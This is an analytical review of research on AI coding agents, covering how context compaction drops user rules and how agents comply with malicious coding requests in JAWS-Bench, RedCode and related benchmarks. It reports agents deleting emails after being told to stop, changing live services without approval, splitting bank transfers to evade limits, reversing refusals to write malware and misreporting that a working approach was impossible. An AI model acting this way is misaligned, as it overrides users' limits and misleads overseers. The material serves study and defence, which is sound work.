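In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue told it "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue sent several messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it kept going until Yue ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

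Willison (2026), who blogs about AI tools, reposted Yue's explanation that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the instruction to wait was lost. OpenClaw is a general agent, but coding agents work in the same kind of loop and also compact their history.

The lost instruction is a plausible but incomplete explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply in which Yue said she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files beforehand, and wondered whether one had remained. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop.

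### How compaction works

The scaffold starts compaction when the session's tokens reach a set share of the context window, usually 90% to 95% (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). With a 200,000-token window and a 90% threshold, compaction starts at 180,000 tokens, about nine times the length of the login repair.

The scaffold then sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the work, and asks for a summary. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, asks the model to cover finished work, current work, the files involved, next steps, technical decisions, and any user constraints that should persist. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 such requests from widely used agents and found that most ask for decisions and next steps.

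Finally, the scaffold starts a fresh context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The model can use information missing from this context only if it finds it again in a file. The next compaction works from the summary, so a rule omitted from one summary will be missing from later ones unless somebody repeats it.

Scaffolds protect some content from being lost in summarisation. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file after compaction, along with up to five files that the agent recently read or edited. Rules for particular folders get less protection because they enter the history when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction summarises them with the rest of the history. An instruction that the user typed early in the session survives only if the summary includes it.

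### What agents do without the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each test session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Ordinary work follows until the history is long enough to compact. The user then asks for something that breaks the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's tool call in response breaks the rule, and nothing is sent or changed.

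Chen ran nine tasks three times each on seven models under seven conditions, for 1,323 sessions. The percentages below show how often the agents took the prohibited action in three of those conditions.

| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
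| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but after the session was summarised once, the violation rate was 30%. DeepSeek and Kimi broke rules more often after a summary had dropped them than when they had never been given them, although the two conditions should produce roughly the same behaviour. Chen suggests that the summary leaves out the rule while making the pending task look normal. With only 27 sessions per model in each condition, however, DeepSeek's gap of 16 violations against 10 could easily be chance.

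To see whether lost rules explained the violations, Chen had a language model check 405 compacted contexts for the rule. The rule survived in 90 of them, and agents never broke it there. It was missing from the other 315, and agents broke it in 38% of those. The overall violation rate for these contexts is therefore

(90 ÷ 405) × 0% + (315 ÷ 405) × 38% ≈ 30%.

Compaction lost the rule 78% of the time, but agents that lost the rule often did not break it. The 405 contexts come from only five of the models, and two-thirds of them come from tests that showed hostile content can bias a summary towards omitting a rule. The overall rate across the 405 contexts matches the 30% in the table only by coincidence.

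These figures alone don't prove that the missing rule caused the violations, because a model that writes poor summaries might also be a careless agent. Chen therefore had some models continue from summaries that other models had written. Here are the violation rates, in per cent, on the five tasks with company-specific rules:

| Author of the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
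|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM's good record came mostly from its summaries. When GLM worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule 53% of the time, and when DeepSeek worked from GLM's, its violation rate fell from 93% to 13%. Violation rates with DeepSeek's summaries also varied by agent, from 33% to 93%, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that the summariser drives the failure and the agent does not.

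Chen also edited summaries by hand. GLM broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when Chen put it back. GLM also never broke the rule with the full history in view, but that history was only 5,900 tokens long, so length could still have a separate effect in much longer sessions.

### Restoring the rule in matched runs

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested cause and effect on a larger scale in *The Missing Boundary*. They built simulated workplace tasks that an agent can finish without overstepping its authority, but at some point the agent also gets access to a tool whose use would overstep it. They ran five models on ten of these tasks, five times each.

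An agent working from a summary that left out the limits on its authority overstepped them in 62% of 250 runs. It never overstepped them in 250 matched runs, which had the same tasks, tools and time pressure but kept the original limits in the agent's context.

One task was to recover a failing online service. The summary kept the goal and mentioned an earlier version of the software that the agent could restore, but omitted the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. In all 25 runs, the agent changed the live service without approval.

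The researchers then took four of the ten tasks and gave the agents summaries that included the limits. The agents committed no violations in 100 runs, compared with 87% when the summaries omitted the limits, so shortening the history caused no violations by itself. The 87% is high partly because the researchers chose tasks that had already produced many violations, so the 62% from all ten tasks is more representative. Neither figure measures how often real summaries lose rules, because the researchers removed the limits deliberately.

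In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a situation much like Yue's. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, they used a scripted message to ask the agent to continue, but did not approve any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some in 30 of them afterwards.

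The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%, close to Chen's 38%). The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary included the rule.

Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened partly because a summary can change the task as well as lose the rule. Wang and colleagues describe a session in which the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. The experiment makes Yue's explanation more credible, although it can't show what happened in Yue's inbox.

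### Company rules and trained-in norms

The damage from a lost rule depends on whether the model would have followed it anyway. Five of Chen's nine tasks used rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, a required language for emails or an approved region for servers. Without these rules, the actions they prohibit would be normal and helpful. The other four tasks involved actions that models often refuse without being told, such as revealing a customer's social security number or turning off security logs.

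Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organisation-specific rules but by only 6 points for the widely shared norms. No agent revealed the social security number or turned off the logs after compaction, presumably because safety training had already taught the models not to. A safety test that covers only well-known harms would therefore miss most of this problem. It would also miss the rules that matter most in everyday coding, such as one team's ban on changing its live site on Fridays, which training can't teach a model.

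How much compaction raises violations also depends on how the rule reaches the agent. Chen gave three models the same organisation-specific rules through different channels. Compaction didn't raise violations when the rule was in the system message, which the scaffold kept in full. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. A company that builds its own agent can put its rules in the system message, but a user who types a rule during a session usually can't.

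Chen's overall rate of 30% reflects heavy compression. In a separate test, summaries of up to 300 words kept 88% of the rules, and agents broke them in 7% of sessions. Summaries limited to 15 words, far too short for real coding work, kept 23% of the rules, and agents broke them in 28% of sessions. But a long session is compacted many times, and Chen found that the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

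The choice of software can also make a previously compliant model break the rules. GLM-5.1 had no violations in Chen's main test, but it broke the rules in 14 of 20 sessions when Chen used the summary tool from LangMem, a library for building agents.

### Losses during real coding work

Chen's sessions are short and staged, whereas Salle and colleagues studied compaction in tasks that take a coding agent hours. In ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The first message includes three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. The researchers checked every summary for these rules.

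On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93, and the thirtieth left out 2.65. Rules were lost even though OpenCode's request for a summary explicitly asks for constraints. Some of the increase may come from a change in the mix of models. At the lowest threshold the researchers tested, the two GPT models summarised the session 15 to 28 times per run on average and Claude Opus 4.6 only about five times, so most of the late summaries probably came from the GPT models.

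GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, and 80% of its summaries contained none of them. GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 on average and never omitted all three.

Task scores often did not reflect these losses. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run when the threshold was 160,000 tokens and about twice when it was 380,000, but its scores were similar. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.6. However, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its saved code, whereas the rules exist only in its context. A developer who judges a compaction method by the agent's task score could therefore choose one that loses rules.

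Some agents cheated on ProgramBench, for example by downloading the original source code. But the cheating began before the first compaction, while the rules were still visible, so lost rules can't explain why it started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating might even contribute to the loss of rules, if a model that is already breaking a rule is less likely to restate it in a summary. Their work shows that coding agents lose rules, but the evidence that this changes their behaviour comes from the staged tests.

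In 44 real Claude Code sessions, a language model found 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. Another check looked for each constraint in the next summary and found that 19% were lost, or 24.5% according to a second judge.

Only 6% of feature requests disappeared, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent may change. A partly built feature leaves evidence in the project's files, but an instruction to pause for review between phases or to leave a certain folder alone usually doesn't.

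### Why the estimates range from 17% to 81%

Wang and colleagues report that only about 17% of constraints survive compaction, compared with 81% in the Claude Code sessions. Part of the gap arises because they count only rules about how to carry out a task, while more than a third of the constraints in the Claude Code sessions describe what to build. Without those feature requests, about 64% of the constraints in the Claude Code sessions survive, all of them instructions about method and scope.

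The choice of model could explain much of the rest. On ProgramBench alone, the share of rules that survived ranged from 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 83% for Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open-weight models. Their one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% of rules, depending on the material.

Their set-up was also demanding. They put a single rule in the first message of a history of about 100,000 tokens. In two of the three scenarios, they had assembled that history from separate conversations. Most compactors did better when the rule came later, and some kept about 90% of rules when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. Real users give instructions throughout a session and may repeat them. In the experiments, repeating the rule or calling it important also helped.

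But the artificial histories can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people wrote in GitHub issues, using records from the coding agents that resolved those issues. The best compactor kept only 28.6% of the constraints.

For someone using a strong model in Claude Code, 64% is probably the better estimate of how many rules survive, but it applies to one compaction. If the same share survived each compaction, about a quarter of the rules would remain after three (0.64³ ≈ 0.26). The true figure could be higher, since a rule kept in one summary may be more likely to be kept in the next.

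### Summaries that change the task

A summary can also add permissions and restrictions that the session record does not support. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) found invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries by two open-weight models, and invented permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. These additions are much rarer than lost rules, and Chu found only weak evidence that the invented restrictions changed what the agent did next. An invented permission could still lead to serious damage if it covered an irreversible action.

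Vague instructions contributed to some of the invented restrictions. Chu's system prompt originally included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with one that explained where requirements come from cut the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 5.0% to 1.8% in one set of tasks. The new wording barely changed how often the agents asked for approvals they needed.

Other errors change the agent's plan. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe a coding agent that had found a way to do exactly what its user wanted. After compaction it built a workaround instead, and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When they replayed the session, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction but in only 13 of 35 with the scaffold's standard summary.

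A different method kept every user message and all of the agent's visible text word for word, and removed tool output and hidden reasoning. The agent then kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs. Keeping user messages also preserves the rules in them, and takes little space when users write as briefly as in the login repair. But Woolford and Suzuki designed the method themselves and tested it on one session, which they had chosen because compaction caused a problem there.

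### Keeping rules outside the summary

Asking the summariser more firmly to preserve rules helps only a little. Wang and colleagues tried a request written specifically to preserve them, and the rules' survival rate in long chat histories stayed below 40%. More reliable methods keep the rules separate, so their survival doesn't depend on the summariser.

Users can protect some rules themselves. VelvetShark, the site of an OpenClaw maintainer, advises putting lasting rules in the agent's instruction files, which survive compaction, rather than in the chat. The equivalent in Claude Code is the project's main instruction file. This works for rules that people know in advance, but not for rules that come up during a session.

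Chen proposes *constraint pinning*, which automates the process. The scaffold copies each rule into a protected store, adds the exact wording back after every compaction and checks that the new context still contains it. In the main test, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

Pinning did not make the agents overcautious either. Chen tested permitted versions of the tasks, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of them, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in their ordinary history.

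However, pinning needs a rule that the scaffold can find and quote, so it can't protect an unstated understanding. It can also fail when a forged operator message withdraws the rule. In Chen's tests, such messages raised violations from 0% to 17%, and a label stating that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced them only to 10%. The pinned rule and the forged message are both text in the same context, and the model can't reliably distinguish which has authority. Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules from outside the context.

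Wang and colleagues use a second, smaller model to read each user message as it arrives and add any lasting rule to a list, which the scaffold attaches to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules in their three test scenarios. They then asked the main model to choose between two actions, one of which broke the rule. It chose correctly about 54% of the time without the list, little better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with it.

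Processing 100,000 tokens of history took the small model between 0.03 and 13 seconds, depending on the number of user messages. It saves time by reading only those messages, so it misses rules in project files or tool output. A list of rules also needs updating when users change their minds, because an outdated ban could block work they have since approved.

Neither method forces an agent to obey the rules it keeps. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user had just repeated the rule. VelvetShark advises OpenClaw users to rely on permission checks and tool restrictions for safety, since an agent can ignore an instruction in a prompt.

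## The same model in chat and in a coding agent: JAWS-Bench

An agent may break a rule after compaction because the rule is no longer in its context. A coding agent can also carry out a harmful request it has just refused, even though both the request and the refusal are still in its context. Saha and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, saw this when they gave models the same malicious requests in chat and in a coding agent. Their benchmark, JAWS-Bench ("Jailbreaks Across Workspaces"), also checks whether the malicious code runs. An earlier benchmark, RedCode, also judged coding agents by what happened on the machine.

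### RedCode: risky operations in code and in plain language

In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 19 coding agents to carry out risky operations, such as deleting an important system file. Each operation came in several forms. Some gave the agent finished code to run, while others gave it a description in plain English, so it had to write the code first. The full set has 4,050 test cases covering 25 kinds of risk.

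The agents worked in isolated containers, and the researchers wrote scripts to check the outcome of each test. If the task was to delete a file, the script checked afterwards whether the file was still in the container. This is more reliable than having a language model read the session record, because the record may not show what changed on the machine. Each test had one of three outcomes: the agent refused, it tried and failed, or it caused the harm.

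Agents refused requests in plain language less often than requests in code. Guo and colleagues suggest that a description seems less risky because the agent still has to interpret it before anything can run. The agents also tended to refuse Bash commands less often than equivalent Python. Adding a persuasive phrase to the code made some agents refuse more, perhaps because it looked like an attempt to get around their safety training.

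The pattern seems to reverse when the task is to write malware. A separate part of RedCode has 160 requests, each made up of a Python function heading and a comment describing what the function should do. Most models refused few of these, even though they had rejected plain-language requests for malware in other benchmarks. Guo and colleagues think safety training covered code-style requests less thoroughly. But they didn't test plain-language versions of the same 160 requests, so this evidence is weaker than that on risky operations, where they compared matching versions.

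Whether a model refuses may depend as much on what it is asked to produce as on how the request is worded. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* mentions an unpublished comparison in which 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but fewer of the matching requests for working code. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

RedCode also includes an early comparison of models on their own and as agents. All nine models refused fewer malware requests as agents, and the average refusal rate fell from 43% to 30%. GPT-3.5 accounts for half of that fall. The agents could see a judge's score and revise their code, and a refusal scored zero. This feedback may have pushed the models towards compliance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working as an agent.

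### Three workspaces and four judges

JAWS-Bench starts the agent in one of three workspaces:

- **An empty folder.** The agent receives one of 182 requests to write a malicious program from scratch. Explicit requests name the kind of attack, while implicit ones only describe what the program should do.
- **A single file.** The folder contains one of 100 malicious programs with a gap in it, and the agent has to fill the gap.
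- **A multi-file project.** The folder contains one of 180 malicious projects in which one function is missing its body, and the agent has to write it.

The empty-folder requests and the single files come from an existing benchmark, RMCBench. To create the multi-file projects, the researchers gave the empty-folder requests to an "uncensored" model, one that doesn't refuse, and discarded two projects that failed their quality checks. The empty-folder and multi-file tests therefore cover nearly the same requests, but the single-file test uses different tasks.

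Saha and colleagues ran seven models in OpenHands, once per task, with nobody to answer the agent's questions. Four judges then assessed the contents of the folder, because an agent can refuse in words while still carrying out the request through tool calls.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the agent had complied and whether the result was harmful. If the result was harmful, a parser checked the code for syntax errors. A separate agent, which could run the files but not edit them, then tried to run the program in an isolated container.

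Let S be the set of requests, C the requests the agent complied with, H those with a harmful result, P those whose code has valid syntax, and R those whose code runs to the end without an error. The four rates are:

compliance rate = |C| ÷ |S|

attack success rate = |C ∩ H| ÷ |S|

valid-syntax rate = |C ∩ H ∩ P| ÷ |S|

runnable rate = |C ∩ H ∩ P ∩ R| ÷ |S|

The bars mean "the number of", and ∩ means that a request belongs to both sets. Every rate has the same denominator, so each one is equal to or lower than the one before it. Here are the results, in per cent, for GPT-4.1 and for the average model:

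| Model and workspace | Complied | Harmful | Valid syntax | Runnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, empty folder | 33 | 32 | 31 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1, single file | 98 | 88 | 41 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1, multi-file project | 97 | 91 | 80 | 44 |
| Average, empty folder | 61 | 58 | 52 | 27 |
| Average, single file | 78 | 71 | 26 | 4 |
| Average, multi-file project | 84 | 74 | 60 | 31 |

GPT-4.1 complied with a third of the requests when it started in an empty folder and almost all of them when part of the program already existed. In the multi-file projects, it complied in 174 of 180 cases, and 79 of the completed projects ran.

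The averages cover slightly different groups of models. The empty-folder row includes Llama 3 8B, the smallest and most compliant of the seven, but the other two rows don't. The six models in all three rows have an average attack success rate of 54% in an empty folder, so the rise to 71% and 74% is a little steeper than the table shows.

### What existing code changes

Saha and colleagues think agents comply more often when files are present because the request looks like ordinary code completion. This fits the finding that models are less safe when they have to infer a harmful goal than when someone states it.

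The wording of the request can have a similar effect without any files. In the empty folder, GPT-4.1's attack success rate was 15% for explicit requests and 49% for implicit ones. The average for all seven models rose from 45% to 71%. (The paper gives two different figures for OpenAI's o1 on implicit requests, 26% and 65%, and this average uses the lower one.)

The rise in attack success does not necessarily mean that the agents contributed more harm. In the empty folder, the agent writes the whole program, while in the other workspaces the attacker already has most of it. The judge counts any completion there as harmful, even if the new code would be harmless by itself. That is a reasonable way to judge the finished program, but completing one function in existing malware may help an attacker less than writing the malware from scratch.

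### Why the single-file programs fail

In the single-file workspace, 71% of results were harmful but only 4% ran. The agents had trouble editing the programs and weren't breaking them out of caution. OpenHands edits a file by finding a piece of text and replacing it, and at least one edit failed in about half of the single-file runs. In about 11% of runs, the agent never recovered and either gave up without changing the code or edited it incorrectly.

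Those unrecovered edits explain only part of the drop. The largest loss is at the syntax check, where the average falls from 71% to 26%. Saha and colleagues also found incomplete edits, broken imports and programs with no entry point. Some failed edits lower the compliance rate instead, because the judge counts a file that still contains its gap as a refusal.

Multi-file projects ran far more often than single files. The researchers attribute this to the surrounding files, which provide the imports, entry points and helper functions that the missing code needs. But the projects and single files come from different tasks, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the extra files helped.

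A low runnable rate offers little protection if it depends on clumsy editing, because a better editing tool could raise the rate without making the model more willing to write malware. The rate also varies with the type of program. Of the rootkit requests, 64% produced harmful code but only 27% produced code that ran. For adware, the figures were 61% and 56%. Saha and colleagues attribute large gaps like the one for rootkits to the special privileges and complicated builds that some programs require.

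### Chat compared with the agent

To measure the effect of the agent, Saha and colleagues sent the explicit empty-folder requests directly to the same seven models, without OpenHands. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Chat | Agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 15% | 0.44 |
| o1 | 10% | 19% | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 64% | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11% | 26% | 2.33 |
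| Mistral Large | 32% | 58% | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 60% | 1.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 2.07 |

Attack success rose for six of the seven models in the agent, and the ratio of the agent rate to the chat rate averaged 1.6. This average gives a lot of weight to models with low starting rates. For example, o1 has a ratio of 1.88, but its rate rose by less than nine points. Averaging the rates first gives 31% in chat and 45% in the agent, a ratio of about 1.4.

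GPT-4.1 is the exception, with an attack success rate in the agent less than half its rate in chat. This is weak evidence that working as an agent made the model more cautious, because an empty folder counts as a refusal, whatever the reason. The agent often stopped to ask a question, got no answer, and never wrote the program. When the researchers judged the session records instead of the folders, they found that the agent had complied with about 35% of requests, almost the same as its attack success rate in chat.

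The agent rates all fit a set of 80 explicit requests, but the chat rates for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large don't. For example, no whole number out of 80 gives GPT-4.1's chat rate of 34.14%. These three chat rates must come from a different number of requests, for unexplained reasons, so the two columns aren't perfectly matched. The comparison also leaves out the implicit requests, which were more successful in the agent.

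### How an agent reverses its own refusal

In a chat, a refusal usually ends the exchange unless the user tries again. The login repair likewise ended when the model sent a reply with no tool call. But when OpenHands runs unattended and the model stops without finishing, the scaffold sends a scripted message telling the model to continue however it thinks suitable and never to ask for human help.

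Saha and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4.1 first refuses to write a program that would flood a server with traffic. After the scripted message arrives, the model uses a planning tool. The resulting plan still describes the original request as unethical, but calls for an educational demonstration instead of another refusal. The model then starts writing code. According to the researchers, in later steps of such sessions the model gradually expands partial snippets into full implementations.

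The scripted message plausibly contributes to these reversals, because it prompts the model for more work right after a refusal. But Saha and colleagues don't report how often refusals were reversed, and they didn't repeat the test without the message. Some of the 1.6-fold increase could come from other differences between chat and OpenHands, such as the tools and the system prompt. A useful follow-up would run the same requests with a scaffold that ends the session when the model refuses.

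The more recent *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar conflict between a model's judgement and its scaffold's instructions. It tested 11 models in up to five scaffolds each. Codex's system prompt tells the agent to keep going until it has fully resolved the request, while two simpler scaffolds, Mini-SWE-agent and Pi, have no such instruction.

In one Codex session, the user asked Kimi-K3 to finish a function and to make a company's support files available without a login. The model recognised that this would expose customer data and considered pausing. But it decided that its instruction to work autonomously ruled out asking for confirmation, so it made the change and published the release. In another run, it interpreted the same instruction as being about finishing tasks, not ignoring safety, and stopped.

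The overall scores are mixed evidence that such instructions make agents less safe. Feng and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and 77% in Codex, although it did equally well on harmless versions of the tasks in both. But for the other eight models tested in both scaffolds, the difference was about five points or less, and three of them were slightly safer in Codex. GLM-5.3 may be unusually sensitive to something in Codex, but the scores alone aren't enough to identify it.

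Saha and colleagues also compared scaffolds on the empty-folder requests and concluded that their findings did not depend on the scaffold. GPT-4.1 had an attack success rate of 32% in OpenHands and 31% in SWE-agent. The rate in Codex was 28%, but that agent ran gpt-5.1-codex-mini, so the effect of the scaffold can't be separated from that of the model. On explicit requests alone, GPT-4.1's rates differed more, at 15% in OpenHands and 29% in SWE-agent.

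### How far to trust the judges

Language models made the first two judgements in JAWS-Bench, so the researchers labelled 100 results themselves as a check. Their labels differed from the judge's on three results, all from the empty folder. The researchers also checked 50 decisions about whether a program ran and found no errors.

This is reassuring, but people and models can agree when applying a rubric that measures the wrong thing. In the file workspaces, the judge mainly has to decide whether the agent filled the gap, which is easier than deciding whether a new program is dangerous. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* reviewed 13 sets of malicious-code requests, including JAWS-Bench, and found that none reported a standard measure of agreement among several raters.

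RedCode's scripts and the checks by Feng and colleagues test for a specific harmful effect, not just whether a program runs. For example, a package installation might look normal in the session record while secretly sending out a password. Feng and colleagues can detect this by checking whether the password reached a server they control. Researchers have to define the harm in advance for this kind of check, which is harder when the agent can write any program.

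### A safety check in the system prompt

Saha and colleagues also tried a simple defence. They told the agent in the system prompt to check the user's request for possible harm before starting work, then check the workspace files, and refuse if it found a problem in either.

They tested it on the multi-file projects with one model from each of five families. Compliance fell by about 19 to 43 percentage points for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B, but hardly changed for Qwen3-235B. Mistral Large had the largest drop, from about 75% to about 32%. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had started above 90%, so they still complied with at least half of the requests.

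Even so, this is a large effect for one instruction, and it suggests that several of the models could recognise a malicious project when told to look for one. Every task in JAWS-Bench is malicious, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. The researchers did not measure how often the instruction makes agents refuse harmless projects, including legitimate security tools, and developers would need to know this before adopting the instruction.

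Results from other tests of safety prompts vary. Guo and colleagues found that such prompts had some effect in RedCode tests, but attack success remained high. *SkillShield* (2026) tested more detailed security instructions on six newer models. Instructions written for a particular class of risk reduced the attack success rate on RedCode's risky operations by a median of 64 percentage points. On average, the models refused 57% of these requests.

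The class of risk a coding agent will face may be unknown in advance, so *SkillShield* also tested a single set of instructions for all classes. With these instructions, the GPT model's attack success rate was 7.4%, compared with 46.7% for the other five models. The GPT model refused almost nothing, but 92.5% of its attempts failed to complete the attack, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

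### Newer models

The main JAWS-Bench test used models from 2024 and 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models, but related tests have included newer models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test in Claude Code with 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones, including sensitive security work such as checking a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each request ten times, without the extra safeguards it may use in its products:

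| Share of requests | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, refused | 83.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| Legitimate, helped | 99.7% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 98.4% |

These models refuse most malicious requests in a coding agent and still help with nearly all legitimate ones. This balance can be hard to maintain. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused too many legitimate ones.

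These refusal rates are not directly comparable with the JAWS-Bench results, so the difference between them does not show progress. GPT-4.1 failed to comply with 85% of the explicit requests in OpenHands, close to Opus 5's 83.6%, but the requests were different and some of GPT-4.1's apparent refusals were unanswered questions. The prompts Anthropic describes, such as requests to create malware, are also more like JAWS-Bench's empty-folder tests than its tests with half-finished projects, where GPT-4.1 complied almost every time.

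Feng and colleagues test recent models more broadly, using 212 risky tasks that include dangerous requests from users and misleading material in the agent's environment. Each task has a harmless counterpart, and a model's safety score includes only the tasks whose counterpart it completed in all four attempts. This keeps a model from looking safe only because it can't do the work, a problem in the padding experiment.

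In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm on 53% of these tasks and the newer Opus 4.8 on 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm on 57% to 64%, depending on the scaffold, although it was at least as good as Opus 4.8 at the harmless tasks. A newer model can therefore be much safer than its predecessor, but ability alone doesn't make a model safer. The researchers turned off the permission checks in Claude Code and Codex, so these figures are for agents without some of their usual protections.

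Neither Anthropic nor Feng and colleagues tested the same requests in chat, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap that Saha and colleagues measured has narrowed. A 2026 study of GitHub Copilot did include a chat baseline. The four Claude and Gemini models it tested refused nearly every request in chat but produced harmful material during a longer coding workflow.

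## Refusing in words while acting through tools

JAWS-Bench compared chat with a full coding scaffold, so the system prompt and the course of the session changed along with the tools. Several papers from 2026 use simpler agents to isolate the effect of the tools. Some compare a session with tools to a matching session without them. Others look for sessions in which the model refuses in words but makes the forbidden tool call anyway.

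### The same transfer with and without tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank whose rules prohibit transferring more than $1,000 at a time and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. They gave two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the same requests and rules with and without a tool for making transfers.

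The researchers measured three things:

- unsafe advice, meaning text that goes against the rules
- attempted violations, meaning prohibited transfers that the bank blocks
- completed violations, meaning prohibited transfers that go through

To separate attempts from completions, they ran the tool sessions in two versions of the bank, one that blocked prohibited transfers and one that recorded them but let them through. Testing 50 requests of each of five types in three set-ups with two models made 1,500 runs.

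The table shows, in per cent, how often each model gave unsafe advice without tools and how often it attempted or completed a prohibited transfer with them.

| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 0 | 85 | 0 | 76 |
| Request that needs arithmetic | 0 | 82 | 18 | 57 |
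| Claim of special authority | 0 | 44 | 2 | 26 |
| Emergency | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

Llama never gave unsafe advice in text, but with tools it broke the rules on every type of request. Mistral did not comply perfectly in text, although the paper's abstract says both models did, and tools made no difference to its violation rate on emergency requests.

In one example, the user asks for a $2,000 transfer and calls it an internal correction. Without tools, the model declines because the amount is over the limit. With tools, in the bank that lets violations through, it makes two transfers of $1,000 each, which breaks the rule against splitting. In the bank that blocks violations, it tries to send the full $2,000 at once. This difference between the banks is odd because the researchers used settings that should make a model respond identically to identical input, and the two banks should look the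 same to the model until one of them blocks something.

On requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted violations in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. Yu and colleagues rightly conclude that counting only completed harm understates the risk. But the 41% is a poor measure of the model's behavior, because half of the 100 runs with tools blocked every violation. The figure must be a share of all 100 runs, since 41% of the 50 runs that allowed violations is not a whole number. Llama therefore probably completed violations in 41 of those 50 runs, or 82%, the same as its attempt rate.

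### A refusal and a forbidden call in one session

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in six fields, including finance, law and IT infrastructure. The models had tools that returned invented confidential data, and a program checked the models' tool calls against a list of forbidden actions. Most of the requests were improper, and many included a known jailbreak technique.

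The researchers looked for sessions in which the model's final reply refused the request and revealed no personal data, although the model had made at least one forbidden call. The share of refusals that this affects is

sessions with a refusal and a forbidden call ÷ all sessions with a refusal.

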